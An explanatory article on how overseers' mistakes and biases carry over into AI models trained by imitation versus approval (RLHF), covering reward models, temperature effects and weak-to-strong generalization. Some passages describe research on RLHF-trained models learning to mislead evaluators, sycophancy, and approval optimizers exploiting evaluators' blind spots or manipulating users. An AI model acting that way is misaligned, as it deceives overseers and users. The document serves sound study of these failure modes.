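# How an Overseer's Mistakes and Biases Reach an AI: Imitation Compared with Optimizing for Approval

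## What is the difference between learning from a human's behavior and learning from a human's approval?

Developers often want an AI system to do something that nobody can write down as a set of rules, such as answering a question helpfully or writing a good summary. People can do these things, so developers use people as the standard. They can record what a person does and train a model to do the same, which is *imitation learning*. Or they can ask a person to judge the model's outputs and train the model to produce the kind that the person rates highly. The best-known form of training on human judgments is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF).

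With both methods, the person makes mistakes, and some of them carry over to the model. Which mistakes carry over, and how often they then occur, depends a good deal on the method.

The *overseer* is the person whose behavior or judgment the model learns from. An overseer who shows how to do a task is a *demonstrator*, and one who rates or compares the model's outputs is an *evaluator*. The same person can be both.

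### Learning from behavior

Imitation starts with demonstrations, each pairing a situation with what the demonstrator did in it. For a language model, these might be a question and a written answer. The developer then trains the model to predict what the demonstrator did. A language model does this one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training raises the probability of the token the demonstrator wrote. The trained model produces an answer by drawing a token at random according to those probabilities, adding it to the text, and repeating until the answer is complete. This makes it an *imitator*, a model that predicts what the demonstrator would do and then does it.

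Lambert (2025) shows in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that training a model to imitate demonstrations by minimizing its prediction error is the same as minimizing the *KL divergence* between the demonstrations and the model. KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, and it is zero only when the two are identical. The ideal imitator therefore gives each answer as often as the demonstrators do. If demonstrators answer a question correctly 90 times in 100 and wrongly 10 times, the training error is lowest when the model also answers wrongly 10 times in 100, because nothing in the procedure marks those answers as mistakes.

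Imitation is more common in machine learning than its name suggests. Christiano (2016), in *How common is imitation?*, pointed out that object recognition systems copy the people who label images, and that translation systems copy human translators. Even reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and error to raise a numerical score, can be used for imitation. In a method that Abbeel and Ng published in 2004, one algorithm learns to tell the expert's behavior from the model's, and reinforcement learning then trains the model to produce behavior that the first algorithm mistakes for the expert's. Christiano's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* explains that this is still copying, since the score measures only resemblance and the model therefore never outperforms the expert. It thus helps to distinguish imitation from optimizing for approval by what the score measures rather than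 by which algorithm raises it.

### Learning from approval

Training for approval needs a starting model that can already produce passable outputs. This model, called the *base policy*, is usually an imitator. The developer has it write two or more answers to each of many questions, and evaluators mark which answer they prefer. They could also grade each answer, but pairwise comparison is the default in RLHF.

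People are too slow and too expensive to judge every answer that the later training will produce. The developer therefore trains another model, the *reward model*, to predict the evaluators' verdicts. It reads a question and an answer and puts out a single number, the score. The link between scores and verdicts is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952, in which the probability that answer A beats answer B is the logistic function of the difference between their scores:

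$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50 percent, a lead of 1 gives 73 percent, and a lead of 2 gives 88 percent. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores. Training adjusts the reward model to maximize the probability that the formula assigns to the evaluators' actual verdicts.

Then the developer pushes the score up, most often by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to fresh questions, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm shifts the model's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Left alone, this process can carry the model far from the kind of text that the evaluators compared, where the scores mean little. The usual remedy is a *KL penalty*, a charge for moving away from the base policy. In the notation of *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement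 Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), simplified a little, the quantity to maximize is

$$R'(x, y) = R(x, y) - \beta \, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}})$$

Here x is the question, y the answer, R the reward model's score, π the model in training and π_base the base policy. The number β sets how strongly the objective penalizes divergence from the base policy. The training program estimates this divergence by comparing how probable each answer it samples is under the two models. With β at 0.1, an answer that has become ten times as probable as it was under the base policy receives a penalty of 0.1 × ln 10, or about 0.23 points of score. A small β penalizes departures only weakly. The optimal policy under this objective multiplies the base policy's probability of each answer by a factor that grows exponentially with the score.

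A simpler way to raise the score, *best-of-N* sampling, leaves the model's parameters unchanged. It draws N answers from the base policy, scores them, and shows the user only the highest-scoring one. Lambert notes that the expensive tiers of chat products, which use extra computation on each query, often use related techniques. Rejection sampling, a closely related method, also trains the model on the highest-scoring answers. This training is ordinary imitation, except that the reward model's scores determine which answers are imitated.

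Any of these procedures yields an *approval optimizer*, a model whose outputs result from a search for the highest possible rating. The *optimization pressure* is how strongly the search favors high ratings, and it rises as N grows or β shrinks. A plain imitator has no comparable setting, because a perfect copy of the human can't be improved further as an imitation.

### Quality, the rating of quality, and the learned rating

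Much confusion about RLHF comes from using the word "reward" for several different things. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) separates them in experiments on programming and other tasks. For programming, *actual quality* was whether a program passed a full suite of tests, 34 on average, which people had designed without a time limit. *Perceived quality* was whether an evaluator with ten minutes judged the program correct. Training used a third measure, an automatic stand-in that counted a program as good if it passed the two simplest tests in the suite.

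Wen and colleagues used this simplified stand-in for a human reviewer because, in a pilot study, their evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program and avoided complicated inputs such as very large numbers. The stand-in correlated with human verdicts at 0.59, nearly the 0.63 correlation between different evaluators' verdicts. Actual correctness correlated with human verdicts at only 0.49.

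If the evaluators' mistakes had been independent, so that one person's mistake on a program made nobody else's more likely, two evaluators would have agreed only because both were often right. From those figures, their verdicts would then have correlated at roughly 0.49 squared, or 0.24. The observed correlation was far higher, at 0.63, so the evaluators seem to have been wrong about the same programs, as one would expect of people who all test with small, easy inputs.

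### Errors that cancel and errors that don't

A *random error* varies from one occasion or person to the next, so it tends to cancel out in an average or a majority vote. A *systematic error* recurs in the same direction, so averaging or voting does not remove it. If five evaluators each misjudge a comparison 20 percent of the time, independently, the majority is wrong only about 6 percent of the time. But if their errors come from a shared misconception, the majority is wrong as often as a single evaluator.

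The Bradley-Terry formula handles random error well but cannot correct systematic error. It assumes that every answer has an underlying strength, which evaluators' verdicts reflect with some noise. Suppose evaluators pick a correct answer over a wrong one 80 percent of the time and make random mistakes otherwise. The fitted scores put the correct answer ahead by 1.39, and more comparisons make that estimate more precise. If the wrong answer sounds more confident and 80 percent of evaluators pick it for that reason, the fitted scores put it ahead by 1.39 instead, and more comparisons make the mistaken estimate more precise. Lambert lists several such biases in preference data: evaluators favor answers for how they open, for their length or formatting, and for agreeing with what the user already believes (*sycophancy*, when the belief is wrong). He considers length and formatting biases easier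 to catch and counteract than sycophancy, which comes from weaknesses that a developer may not think to mention in the evaluators' instructions.

People also make errors both in doing a task and in judging it, and someone good at one may be bad at the other. Suppose a programmer miscounts the steps of a loop in one function out of fifty but always makes her code work for very large inputs. When she reviews other people's code, she easily spots miscounted loops, but she runs only two small tests, so she misses programs that break on large inputs. An imitator trained on her code will occasionally miscount loops but will handle large inputs. An approval optimizer trained on her reviews will learn to count loops correctly, but nothing in its training will push it to handle large inputs. If programs that ignore large inputs are shorter, and she likes short programs, the training will push it to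 write programs that break on large inputs.

Her reviewing has a *blind spot*, a kind of wrong output that an evaluator accepts as right, but she doesn't make the same mistake when she codes. Another programmer might catch the mistake when reviewing but make it when coding. Whether people are more reliable as demonstrators or as evaluators therefore depends on the task and on how much time they get for each job.

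### Christiano's copycat and the approval-directed agent

The comparison goes back to essays that Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, wrote in the mid-2010s, before either method had produced a chat assistant. He was looking for an alternative to AI systems that pursue a goal in the world by whatever means work, since such a system could do great damage if its designers got the goal slightly wrong. (He was also the lead author of a 2017 paper that Lambert treats as the primary reference for modern RLHF.)

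Christiano's *Against mimicry* describes one candidate, the "copycat", which predicts how its user would act in its position and then acts that way. To picture a person in a machine's position, he suggested imagining the user at a remote control, sending the same kinds of commands that the AI would send. The appeal was that a copycat "never does anything you wouldn't do", so it would not scheme to take over the world unless its user would. Christiano thought the idea was better than it first appears but still seriously flawed, chiefly because a machine that cannot match a person exactly may copy the wrong parts of what the person does. For example, a robot might be able to reproduce only a person's failures at stacking blocks.

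His other candidate, the approval-directed agent, takes whichever action its overseer would rate most highly. Christiano's *In defense of maximization* describes a version in which most actions go ahead without human involvement. The overseer reviews a small fraction of them beforehand, and the system chooses every action as if it might be reviewed. He liked that the overseer approves of actions rather than distant outcomes. A system that maximizes an outcome can reach it in a way nobody foresaw, but here a person can look at the next step and refuse it, with other AI systems helping to point out problems. The weakness he saw is that approval is a proxy for good consequences, and a system that maximizes approval searches for cases where approval and good consequences differ, such as an action that the overseer misunderstands. He thought this probably did not rule out the approach.

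According to *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, learning from approval works best with weak reasoners, which are unlikely to fool the user, and imitation works best with powerful ones, which can copy a person successfully. Both approaches have trouble with a system whose abilities are uneven, so that it can manipulate its user but can't imitate them well. Christiano expected practical systems to be uneven in this way.

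Imitation still has defenders. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) explain why they reject six arguments that an advanced imitator of humans could cause human extinction, including one Christiano made in 2016. Even if they are right, an imitator can still copy everyday mistakes, such as a demonstrator's bad arithmetic.

### Language models get both

In practice, developers usually combine the methods, training language models first by imitation and then for approval. OpenAI's InstructGPT set this pattern in 2022. By Lambert's account, OpenAI took a model that had learned to predict web text, trained it on roughly 10,000 examples of instructions with good answers, fitted a reward model to comparisons on 33,000 prompts, and ran reinforcement learning on another 31,000 prompts. Wen and colleagues followed the same order on a small scale, training their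 programming model to imitate reference solutions before training it against the two simple tests.

Training recipes have since gained more steps. Lambert reports that strong models now write most of the example answers used to train other models, and that a growing share of reinforcement learning uses mathematics and coding tasks, where a program can check the result. Leading laboratories still value human preference data highly. The role of human demonstrators has therefore shrunk more than that of human evaluators. But people still wrote most of the web text used in pretraining, and a model that writes examples for another model can pass on any mistakes it learned from them.

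A finished assistant can therefore have both a popular misconception copied from web text and a confident manner acquired because evaluators liked it. The approval stage also affects copied errors, making an error rarer if evaluators notice it and more common if they find it attractive.

### Detecting, bounding and correcting an error

An overseer who expects some errors to get through will first want to know who, if anyone, can detect them in the demonstrations, the ratings or the model's outputs. A second reader may catch a demonstrator's slip in a minute. An evaluator who rereads her own ratings will not find her blind spot, because every wrong answer she accepted looks right to her.

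*Bounding* an error means stating in advance how much it can reduce actual quality. A useful bound might be that the model will err at most twice as often as its demonstrator, or that its quality will fall by no more than a certain amount for a given optimization pressure. A bound is only as reliable as its assumptions, for instance that the model meets the same kinds of situations in use as in training.

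To *correct* an error is to reduce it by improving the oversight. More demonstrations or ratings are enough to correct many random errors. A systematic error needs a different kind of oversight, such as an evaluator with more time, better tools or a full set of tests. The resources this takes can differ greatly between showing a model what to do and judging what it has done.

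## Which of a demonstrator's errors does an imitator copy?

Suppose again that a programmer miscounts the steps of a loop in one function out of fifty. If she slips at random, a model trained on her code learns to give the correct count a probability of 98 percent in any loop. If she instead miscounts every loop that runs backward, and such loops appear in one function out of fifty, the model learns that the wrong count is almost certain in a backward loop. Her error rate is 2 percent either way. The developer can get rid of the random slips by changing how the program draws tokens from the model's probabilities, but that change won't remove the backward-loop errors.

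The setting that matters is the *temperature*, T. Before each draw, the program raises every probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

$$p_i' = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

A temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, and lower temperatures favor the answers that were already likely. If three answers have probabilities of 70, 20 and 10 percent, a temperature of 0.5 makes these about 91, 7 and 2 percent, and a temperature of 0.25 raises the first to more than 99 percent. Near zero, the model always gives the most likely answer.

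### Low temperature as a majority vote

*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proves that an imitator sampled at a temperature of 1 cannot beat its best demonstrator. The proof assumes unlimited data and demonstrators who all answer the same questions equally often. The ideal imitator's probabilities are then the plain average of the demonstrators' probabilities, so its expected score is the average of their scores, which can't exceed the best demonstrator's score.

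At low temperature, the model gives the answer with the highest average probability across the demonstrators, which amounts to a majority vote among them. This vote can outperform every individual demonstrator, and the model outperforms its best demonstrator at every sufficiently low temperature if and only if the vote does.

Even with a single demonstrator, a low-temperature imitator can avoid copying errors. If she usually picks the best answer but sometimes picks at random, the best answer is still her most frequent one, so a low-temperature copy of her makes none of her random errors. An imitator can gain even more from several specialists. Suppose three demonstrators take a test in three subjects, with ten possible answers to each question. Each knows a different subject perfectly and guesses evenly among the ten answers in the other two, so each scores 40 percent overall. An imitator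 trained on all three also scores 40 percent at a temperature of 1. But on any given question, one demonstrator knows the right answer and the other two guess, so the right answer has an average probability of 40 percent and each wrong one about 7 percent. At low temperature, the imitator therefore answers every question correctly.

That works only because the demonstrators guess when they don't know the answer. If the two nonspecialists shared a false belief, they would outvote the specialist.

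### The chess experiment

Zhang and colleagues tested their theory by training small language models, with 50 million parameters each, on records of human games from the chess website Lichess. The models learned to predict the text of a game one character at a time, without seeing a board or the rules. One model learned only from the games of players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300, and a third up to 1500. Higher ratings mean stronger players. To rate the models, the researchers had each one play 300 games against three levels of the chess engine Stockfish. A model that failed to produce a legal move in five tries lost the game.

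At a temperature of 0.001, the models capped at 1000 and 1300 both played at a rating of about 1500, well above anyone they had learned from. They beat their caps only at low temperatures, and the model capped at 1500 never beat its cap.

The improvement came mostly from a few positions. For the model capped at 1000, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the chance of winning, as Stockfish estimated it, from 37.8 to just under 40 percent on average, but in some positions the gain was above 5 percentage points. This fits how weak players tend to lose, which is by playing reasonable moves for a while and then blundering at a critical moment. If they blunder in different ways, each blunder gets too few votes to be chosen.

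Zhang and colleagues attribute the third model's failure to improve on its demonstrators to a lack of diversity in its data. In positions that came up often, players' choices varied less as the cap on ratings rose. The researchers suggest that a player rated 1000 plays like one rated 1500 who makes random mistakes, but that a player rated 1500 doesn't play like a noisy version of one rated 2000. Players rated 1500 may be missing the same ideas, which a vote among them can't supply. Results from three caps are weak evidence for this explanation, though. None of the models got much past 1500, so the cause may instead be that a small model has trouble getting further when it plays without being shown the board.

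### When demonstrators share an error

An imitator can outperform its demonstrators by giving their most common answer, but this removes errors only if the demonstrators err independently. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call this *skill denoising* in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* and tested it with invented facts about fictional people and places. In one run, 100 simulated experts each knew a random 20 percent of the facts and held a random false belief in place of every other fact. A language model trained on text by all 100 answered more than 80 percent of questions correctly at a temperature of 0, but did about as badly as a single expert at a temperature of 1.

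Real people are less convenient, since nonexperts often share their misconceptions, as Abreu and colleagues acknowledge. An example shows what this does to an imitator. Suppose that on 90 percent of questions people are right 70 percent of the time and their errors scatter over many wrong answers. On the other 10 percent of questions, 70 percent of people share one wrong answer and the remaining 30 percent are right. An ideal imitator would then answer as follows:

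| | Ordinary sampling (temperature 1) | Always the commonest answer |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 66% | 90% |
| Wrong, scattered error | 27% | 0% |
| Wrong, shared misconception | 7% | 10% |

The second imitator is much more accurate, so anyone who measured only accuracy would choose it. But all its remaining errors come from the shared misconception, and on questions where people hold that misconception, it gives the wrong answer every time, instead of 70 percent of the time. So imitation can amplify errors too. This also happens with a falsehood that most writers repeat knowingly.

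Sampling at a temperature near zero amplifies an error only if it is already the most common answer. If 40 percent of demonstrators make a mistake and the other 60 percent give the same correct answer, the mistake disappears. Adding more demonstrators of the same kind doesn't help when the most common answer is wrong.

An imitator can do better when its demonstrators write mostly about what they know. The proof that an ordinary imitator cannot beat its best demonstrator assumed that all demonstrators answer the same questions equally often, but lawyers write more about law than cryptographers do. Suppose a lawyer and a cryptographer are each right 90 percent of the time in their own field and 30 percent of the time in the other's, so that each scores 60 percent on a test covering both equally. If each wrote half of the text on each subject, an ordinary imitator would also score 60 percent.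 If each wrote 90 percent of the text in their own field, the imitator would score 0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × 30, or 84 percent, even at a temperature of 1.

Abreu and colleagues call this *skill selection*. For two demonstrators, a and b, their condition is that the following quantity must be positive on average over the test questions:

$$\big(r_a(x) - r_b(x)\big)\big(g(a|x) - g(b|x)\big)$$

r is how well each writer does on question x, and g is the share of the training text on that question that writer wrote. The condition requires that people who know more about a topic also write more about it. In the paper's simulations, a model came close to perfect accuracy with enough experts, even when each knew only 1 percent of the facts, and accuracy rose as the experts kept more strictly to their own subjects. The condition probably holds for cryptography, but it is much less likely to hold for nutrition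 or investing, because nonexperts write a lot about them.

An imitator can also answer questions that no demonstrator could answer alone, by combining facts from different people, though this proved harder. Abreu and colleagues asked questions that required two linked facts, one known only to one expert and the other only to another. A model that had to answer directly got 34 percent right, compared with 20 percent for a simple shortcut based on which names tend to occur together. Letting the model write out the intermediate step raised its accuracy above 60 percent.

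### Demonstrators of uneven skill

Many data sets mix skilled demonstrators with unskilled ones. Plain imitation averages over them, and whether this makes the imitator mediocre depends on which errors the unskilled demonstrators make and how much data comes from skilled ones.

Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, worked with demonstrations by six people who steered a robot arm to pick up a square nut and place it on a rod. Two of the six were good at it, two were middling and two were poor, and each pair supplied 100 demonstrations. The table gives the percentage of attempts in which the trained robot succeeded:

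| Demonstrations used | Plain imitation | Weighted by estimated expertise |
|---|---|---|
| Poor only | 39.3 | 46.7 |
| Middling only | 45.3 | 53.3 |
| Good only | 66.0 | 72.7 |
| Poor and good | 73.3 | 77.3 |
| All three | 78.0 | 78.0 |

Plain imitation did better with both the good and the poor demonstrations than with the good ones alone, so a developer who throws out every poor demonstration can end up with a worse robot. Adding the poor demonstrations also doubled the amount of data, so this doesn't show that they are as useful as the same number of extra good ones would have been.

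The right-hand column comes from the method that Beliaev and colleagues proposed, which estimates how skilled each demonstrator is without any ratings or scores. It needs to know only who gave which demonstration. For tasks with a fixed list of possible actions, it models demonstrator i as a blend of a perfect performer and a random one:

$$\pi_i(a|s) = \rho_i(s)\,\pi^*(a|s) + \frac{1 - \rho_i(s)}{|\mathcal{A}|}$$

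Here π* is the ideal behavior in situation s, |𝒜| is the number of possible actions, and ρ, between 0 and 1, is the demonstrator's expertise. With ten possible actions, one of them best, a demonstrator with expertise 0.5 takes the best action 55 percent of the time. Training estimates the ideal behavior and each demonstrator's expertise together, by finding the combination that makes the recorded actions most probable. It rates people as experts if their actions fit a common pattern and as noisy if their actions scatter. The odd choices of noisy demonstrators then have little influence on the learned behavior.

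In a simulated obstacle-avoidance task, Beliaev and colleagues used ten demonstrators, nine of whom acted almost entirely at random. Plain imitation earned an average reward of 0.18 out of 1, and the weighted method earned 0.91. Plain imitation averaged only 0.63 even when all ten demonstrators were competent, so the nine bad ones account for only part of the difference. The weighted method also correctly ranked groups of human chess players by skill from their endgame moves alone, though its estimates ranged only from 0.921 for the weakest fifth to 0.933 for the strongest.

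The method treats a lack of skill as randomness. If most demonstrators share a bad habit, such as gripping the nut at an awkward angle, the common pattern will include that habit, and the method may rate the one person who grips the nut properly as less expert. Beliaev and colleagues list other models of poor performance as future work. On the robot task, the method also lost its advantage over plain imitation when training used all the demonstrations.

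A developer who already knows how skilled the demonstrators are doesn't need to estimate it. The developers of Maia, a family of chess programs, trained a separate network for each band of player ratings, such as 1100 to 1200 or 1900 to 2000. Choosing the higher band leaves out mistakes that only weaker players make but keeps those typical of players rated 1900 to 2000. The developers wanted to keep these mistakes because Maia is meant to play like people.

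### What determines whose level a model copies

Web text comes with no ratings. A language model trained on it has to predict good and bad writers alike, and its best clue to who is writing is the text so far.

Suppose half of all programmers are careful and put a bug in 5 percent of their functions, while the other half are careless and put one in 40 percent. With no context, the next function has a 22.5 percent chance of containing a bug. If the previous function in the file contained a bug, the odds are 8 to 1 that its author is careless, and the chance of a bug in the next function rises to 36 percent. After a clean function, it drops to about 19 percent. An ideal imitator will therefore write more bugs in a buggy file, even if it could write the function correctly, because it predicts what this author would write.

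Chen and colleagues reported in 2021 that Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code, produced buggier code when the code it was given contained bugs. Codex had learned by imitation. Newer coding models are also trained with reinforcement learning that rewards programs for passing tests, which pushes them toward correct code regardless of the quality of the surrounding code. The Codex result is therefore better evidence about imitation than about current coding assistants.

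Lowering the temperature doesn't solve the problem, because the imitator then favors whatever is most common among the kind of writers who would have produced the context. If most careless programmers forget to check for empty input, a low-temperature imitator will omit the check every time in a file that looks careless. A user who writes badly can therefore get worse answers from an imitator than a user who writes well.

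### Strong students and weak supervisors

The imitator described so far learns only from its demonstrators. A large pretrained model has already learned a good deal about a task before anyone demonstrates it, and this changes which errors it copies.

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this at OpenAI with a small model in the role of the human. They trained the small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model to reproduce those labels, mistakes included. They then compared this student with a copy of the large model that had trained on correct labels. Their measure was the share of the gap between the two that the student closed:

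$$\text{performance gap recovered} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak supervisor}}{\text{strong ceiling} - \text{weak supervisor}}$$

If the supervisor scores 60 percent, the ceiling is 90 percent and the student reaches 75 percent, the student has recovered half of the 30-point gap. A student that copied the supervisor perfectly would also score 60 percent and recover none of it.

Students almost always beat their supervisors. On 22 language tasks, a GPT-4 student with a supervisor at about the level of GPT-2 typically recovered about half of the gap. On chess puzzles, students recovered over 40 percent when the supervisor was not much smaller than the student, and almost nothing when it was tiny. Students did worst at predicting which of two chatbot answers people prefer, usually recovering about 10 percent. Developers train reward models on this task, so the approval stage may benefit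 least from this effect.

The students agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, so they must have copied some of the errors. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the data, as it began to fit the supervisor's mistakes. Yet larger students repeated fewer of these mistakes than smaller ones. Burns and colleagues reduced the copying further by adding a training term that rewards the student for confident predictions, even where they contradict the label. With the largest student and the smallest supervisor, this raised the typical recovery on language tasks from about 25 to nearly 80 percent.

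A student was more likely to copy errors that it could easily predict. In one test, Burns and colleagues built supervisors that used only some of the features available to the student, so that the student could reproduce their answers exactly. The student copied their mistakes and was hardly more accurate than they were. When the researchers instead made equally inaccurate labels by flipping correct ones at random, the student became far more accurate than its labels. When they added random flips to a predictable supervisor's labels, the student filtered out the flips but kept the supervisor's own mistakes, recovering roughly the accuracy that the supervisor had before the flips.

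Burns and colleagues also made imitation trivial by writing the supervisor's verdict into each question. Recovery fell from about 20 percent to 0.2 percent, and the confidence term helped little. They consider this a serious limit on their analogy between small models and human supervisors. A language model is trained on an enormous amount of human writing and may be very good at predicting human mistakes, whereas their student models had little training in predicting a small model's mistakes. Human supervisors may therefore pass on more of their errors than the small models did.

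Later theory explains why accuracy is a poor guide to what a student will inherit. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, analyzed students that are linear, meaning that training on a mixture of two sets of labels gives the same mixture of the two resulting students. In the simplest case the supervisor's error splits into a part that the student can represent and a part that it can't:

$$\text{supervisor's error} = \text{inherited part} + \text{filtered part}$$
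$$\text{student's error} = \text{inherited part} + A$$

A is the error the student would make even with perfect labels, so the student is more accurate than its supervisor when the filtered part is larger than A. In an example from Li and Cai, two supervisors have the same average squared error of 5, but the student's error is 6 if it can represent the larger part of the supervisor's error and 3 if it can't. They also prove that unlimited unlabeled data may not be enough to tell which case applies. The developer needs some labels known to be correct.

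Other explanations concern training. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) shows that a student trained on limited data may be unable to reproduce its teacher exactly. Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, found that with plentiful data a student first corrects wrong labels but can then get worse if training goes on too long, much as OpenAI's student models did. None of these mechanisms removes every blind spot. In the linear setting of *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026), the teacher's blind spots limit how well the student can do, and in matching its teacher the student discards things it could have learned.

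A supervisor's bias can also do more harm when the student's examples differ from those the supervisor learned on. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, use the example of telling cows from camels when most cows stand in pastures and most camels in deserts. A supervisor that partly relies on the background may mislabel a cow in a desert. In their theoretical model, the student always beats the supervisor given enough labels if such unusual pictures are equally common in the supervisor's training data and in the pictures it labels. If the proportions differ, the student may not beat the supervisor even with unlimited labels. Retraining the student on the examples it was most confident about improved results on several image tasks.

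Developers can also try to remove doubtful labels before the student sees them. *Trust Functions* (2026) describes a predictor that uses the weak model's internal activations to estimate which of that model's labels are correct, so that the student can train only on those. Developers have no comparable access to a human supervisor's brain, so they would have to rely on signs such as hesitation or disagreement between supervisors. Those signs would not reveal a misconception that all the supervisors hold confidently.

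The highest reported recovery comes from *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, in which Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents search for better training methods. On a data set of chat preferences, two human researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 23 percent of the gap. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 97 percent in five days. Several of their best methods estimate which weak labels are likely to be wrong and give those labels less weight. The agents, however, could submit predictions as often as they liked and get back a score based on the correct answers. A developer whose model is more capable than every available supervisor would have no such score. When the researchers tried one of the best methods on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4.0, with Anthropic's production training setup, the improvement was half a point, which was within the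 noise.

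## How close to the demonstrator is an imitator guaranteed to perform?

An imitator also makes mistakes of its own, because training never makes the copy exact. On a task with many steps, a small difference can grow into a large one. Theorists have therefore looked for bounds on the *shortfall*, the amount by which an imitator does worse on average than its demonstrator. An imitator can do better than its demonstrator, as the chess models did at low temperature, but these bounds don't guarantee that.

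### The classic bound

Suppose a task takes H steps, a complete run earns between 0 and R points, and the demonstrator always does the same thing in the same situation. A developer checks the demonstrator's runs and finds that the imitator would have acted differently at a fraction ε of the steps, which is the imitator's error rate.

Until its first mistake, the imitator has done exactly what the demonstrator would have done, so it makes that mistake in a situation of the kind that the demonstrations cover. Each run has H steps, so the chance of making any mistake is at most H × ε. A run without mistakes earns what the demonstrator would have earned, and a run with a mistake loses at most R points. Therefore:

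$$\text{shortfall} \le R \times H \times \varepsilon$$

With 100 steps worth up to 1 point each, R and H are both 100. An error rate of 1 percent then gives a bound of 100 points, which is useless because no run can lose more than that. An error rate of 0.1 percent gives a bound of 10 points. Someone who answered 100 unrelated questions with an error rate of 1 percent would lose 1 point on average.

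The worst case can happen. An imitator with an error rate of 1 percent might always go wrong at the first step and never at any other, and if the first step decides everything, it loses all 100 points. If the imitator instead has a 1 percent chance of a mistake at every step, and its first mistake ruins the rest of the run, it loses about 37 points on average, according to a formula in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020). With a 0.1 percent chance at every step, the average loss is about 5 points.

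This problem is called *compounding error*. A mistake takes the imitator into situations the demonstrator never encountered, so the training data doesn't cover them and further mistakes become more likely. A self-driving car that drifts toward the edge of the road gets camera images that no careful driver recorded, so it may steer badly and drift farther. The same can happen to a language model after a wrong word, because it continues from its own text.

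### Asking the demonstrator about the imitator's mistakes

One remedy is to collect demonstrations in the situations the imitator gets into. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) proposed an algorithm for this called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. The developer trains an imitator on ordinary demonstrations, lets it run, and records the situations it encounters. The demonstrator then says what she would have done in each one. The developer adds her answers to the old data, trains a new imitator on all of it, and repeats the process.

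The bound then becomes:

$$\text{shortfall} \le u \times H \times \varepsilon$$

Here ε is the error rate on the imitator's own runs, and u is the most points a single wrong action can lose if the demonstrator takes over right after it. A driver who has drifted a little can steer back, so that mistake loses few points. If no mistake loses more than 1 point, an error rate of 1 percent gives a bound of 1 point instead of 100. But if a single mistake can send the car over a cliff, u can be as large as 100, and the bound is no better than before.

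An error rate of 1 percent is also harder to reach with DAgger, because the imitator has to match the demonstrator in unusual situations as well as ordinary ones. The demonstrator may also be less reliable in unusual situations. A careful driver who has never skidded would have to say how to steer out of a skid, and the imitator would learn her answer whether or not it was right.

### Counting whole runs instead of steps

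*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that the classic bound is often too pessimistic about long tasks. When each step is worth up to 1 point, R equals H, so the classic bound grows with the square of the number of steps. This led many researchers to think that imitation without queries must get much worse as tasks get longer. The paper directly bounds the share of complete runs in which the imitator departs from the demonstrator at all, instead of bounding the error rate per step and multiplying by H.

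Their result applies to training with *logarithmic loss*, which is how developers normally train language models. At each step, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the demonstrator's action. Minimizing the total finds the model that makes the recorded runs, taken as wholes, most probable. For a deterministic demonstrator, one who always acts the same way in the same situation, the following bound then holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

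$$\text{shortfall} \le \frac{8R \, \ln(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

The number of demonstrations is n, and |Π| is the number of *policies*, or rules for choosing actions, among which training selects. H does not appear. The bound still grows with H when every step earns points, because R does, but the growth is linear. With a million candidate policies, 10,000 demonstrations and 95 percent confidence, the shortfall on the 100-step task is at most 1.4 points. (Real neural networks have far more possible settings than that, so theorists replace the count with other measures of complexity.)

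Whole runs help because enough of them will almost certainly expose a policy that departs from the demonstrator, no matter how long each run is. If a candidate policy departs from her in 1 percent of complete runs, its chance of agreeing with her throughout 10,000 demonstrations is 0.99 to the power of 10,000, which is practically zero.

The bound is linear only if the imitator uses the same parameters at every step, so that what it learns from step 5 also applies at step 50. Most imitators do this. If an imitator has a separate rule for each step, every added step multiplies the number of candidate policies. The logarithm of that number, which appears in the bound, then grows in proportion to H, and the bound is quadratic again.

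Foster and colleagues tested the prediction by training neural networks to imitate other neural networks. In a simulated walking task and the Atari game Beamrider, they scaled the rewards so that runs of different lengths were comparable, and the shortfall did not rise significantly with length. It did rise in a task that involved closing brackets in the right order, where longer sequences require a more complex policy, so the imitator has more to learn.

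### Demonstrators who vary

Human demonstrators are rarely deterministic. A writer who gets the same question twice will probably write two different answers, so an imitator has to learn how often she gives each answer, and frequency estimates improve slowly. Foster and colleagues prove that the worst-case shortfall is then proportional to R divided by the square root of n, so halving it takes four times as many demonstrations, compared with twice as many for a deterministic demonstrator. Queries don't help in general, but the results are better if no single action, good or bad, affects later reward much.

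Matching a demonstrator who makes random slips is easier than working out what she would have done without them. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) analyzes a learner that sees only corrupted demonstrations and is supposed to recover the uncorrupted policy. If a share η of actions is corrupt, the paper's bound contains the factor

$$\frac{1}{(1-\eta)^{H+2}}$$

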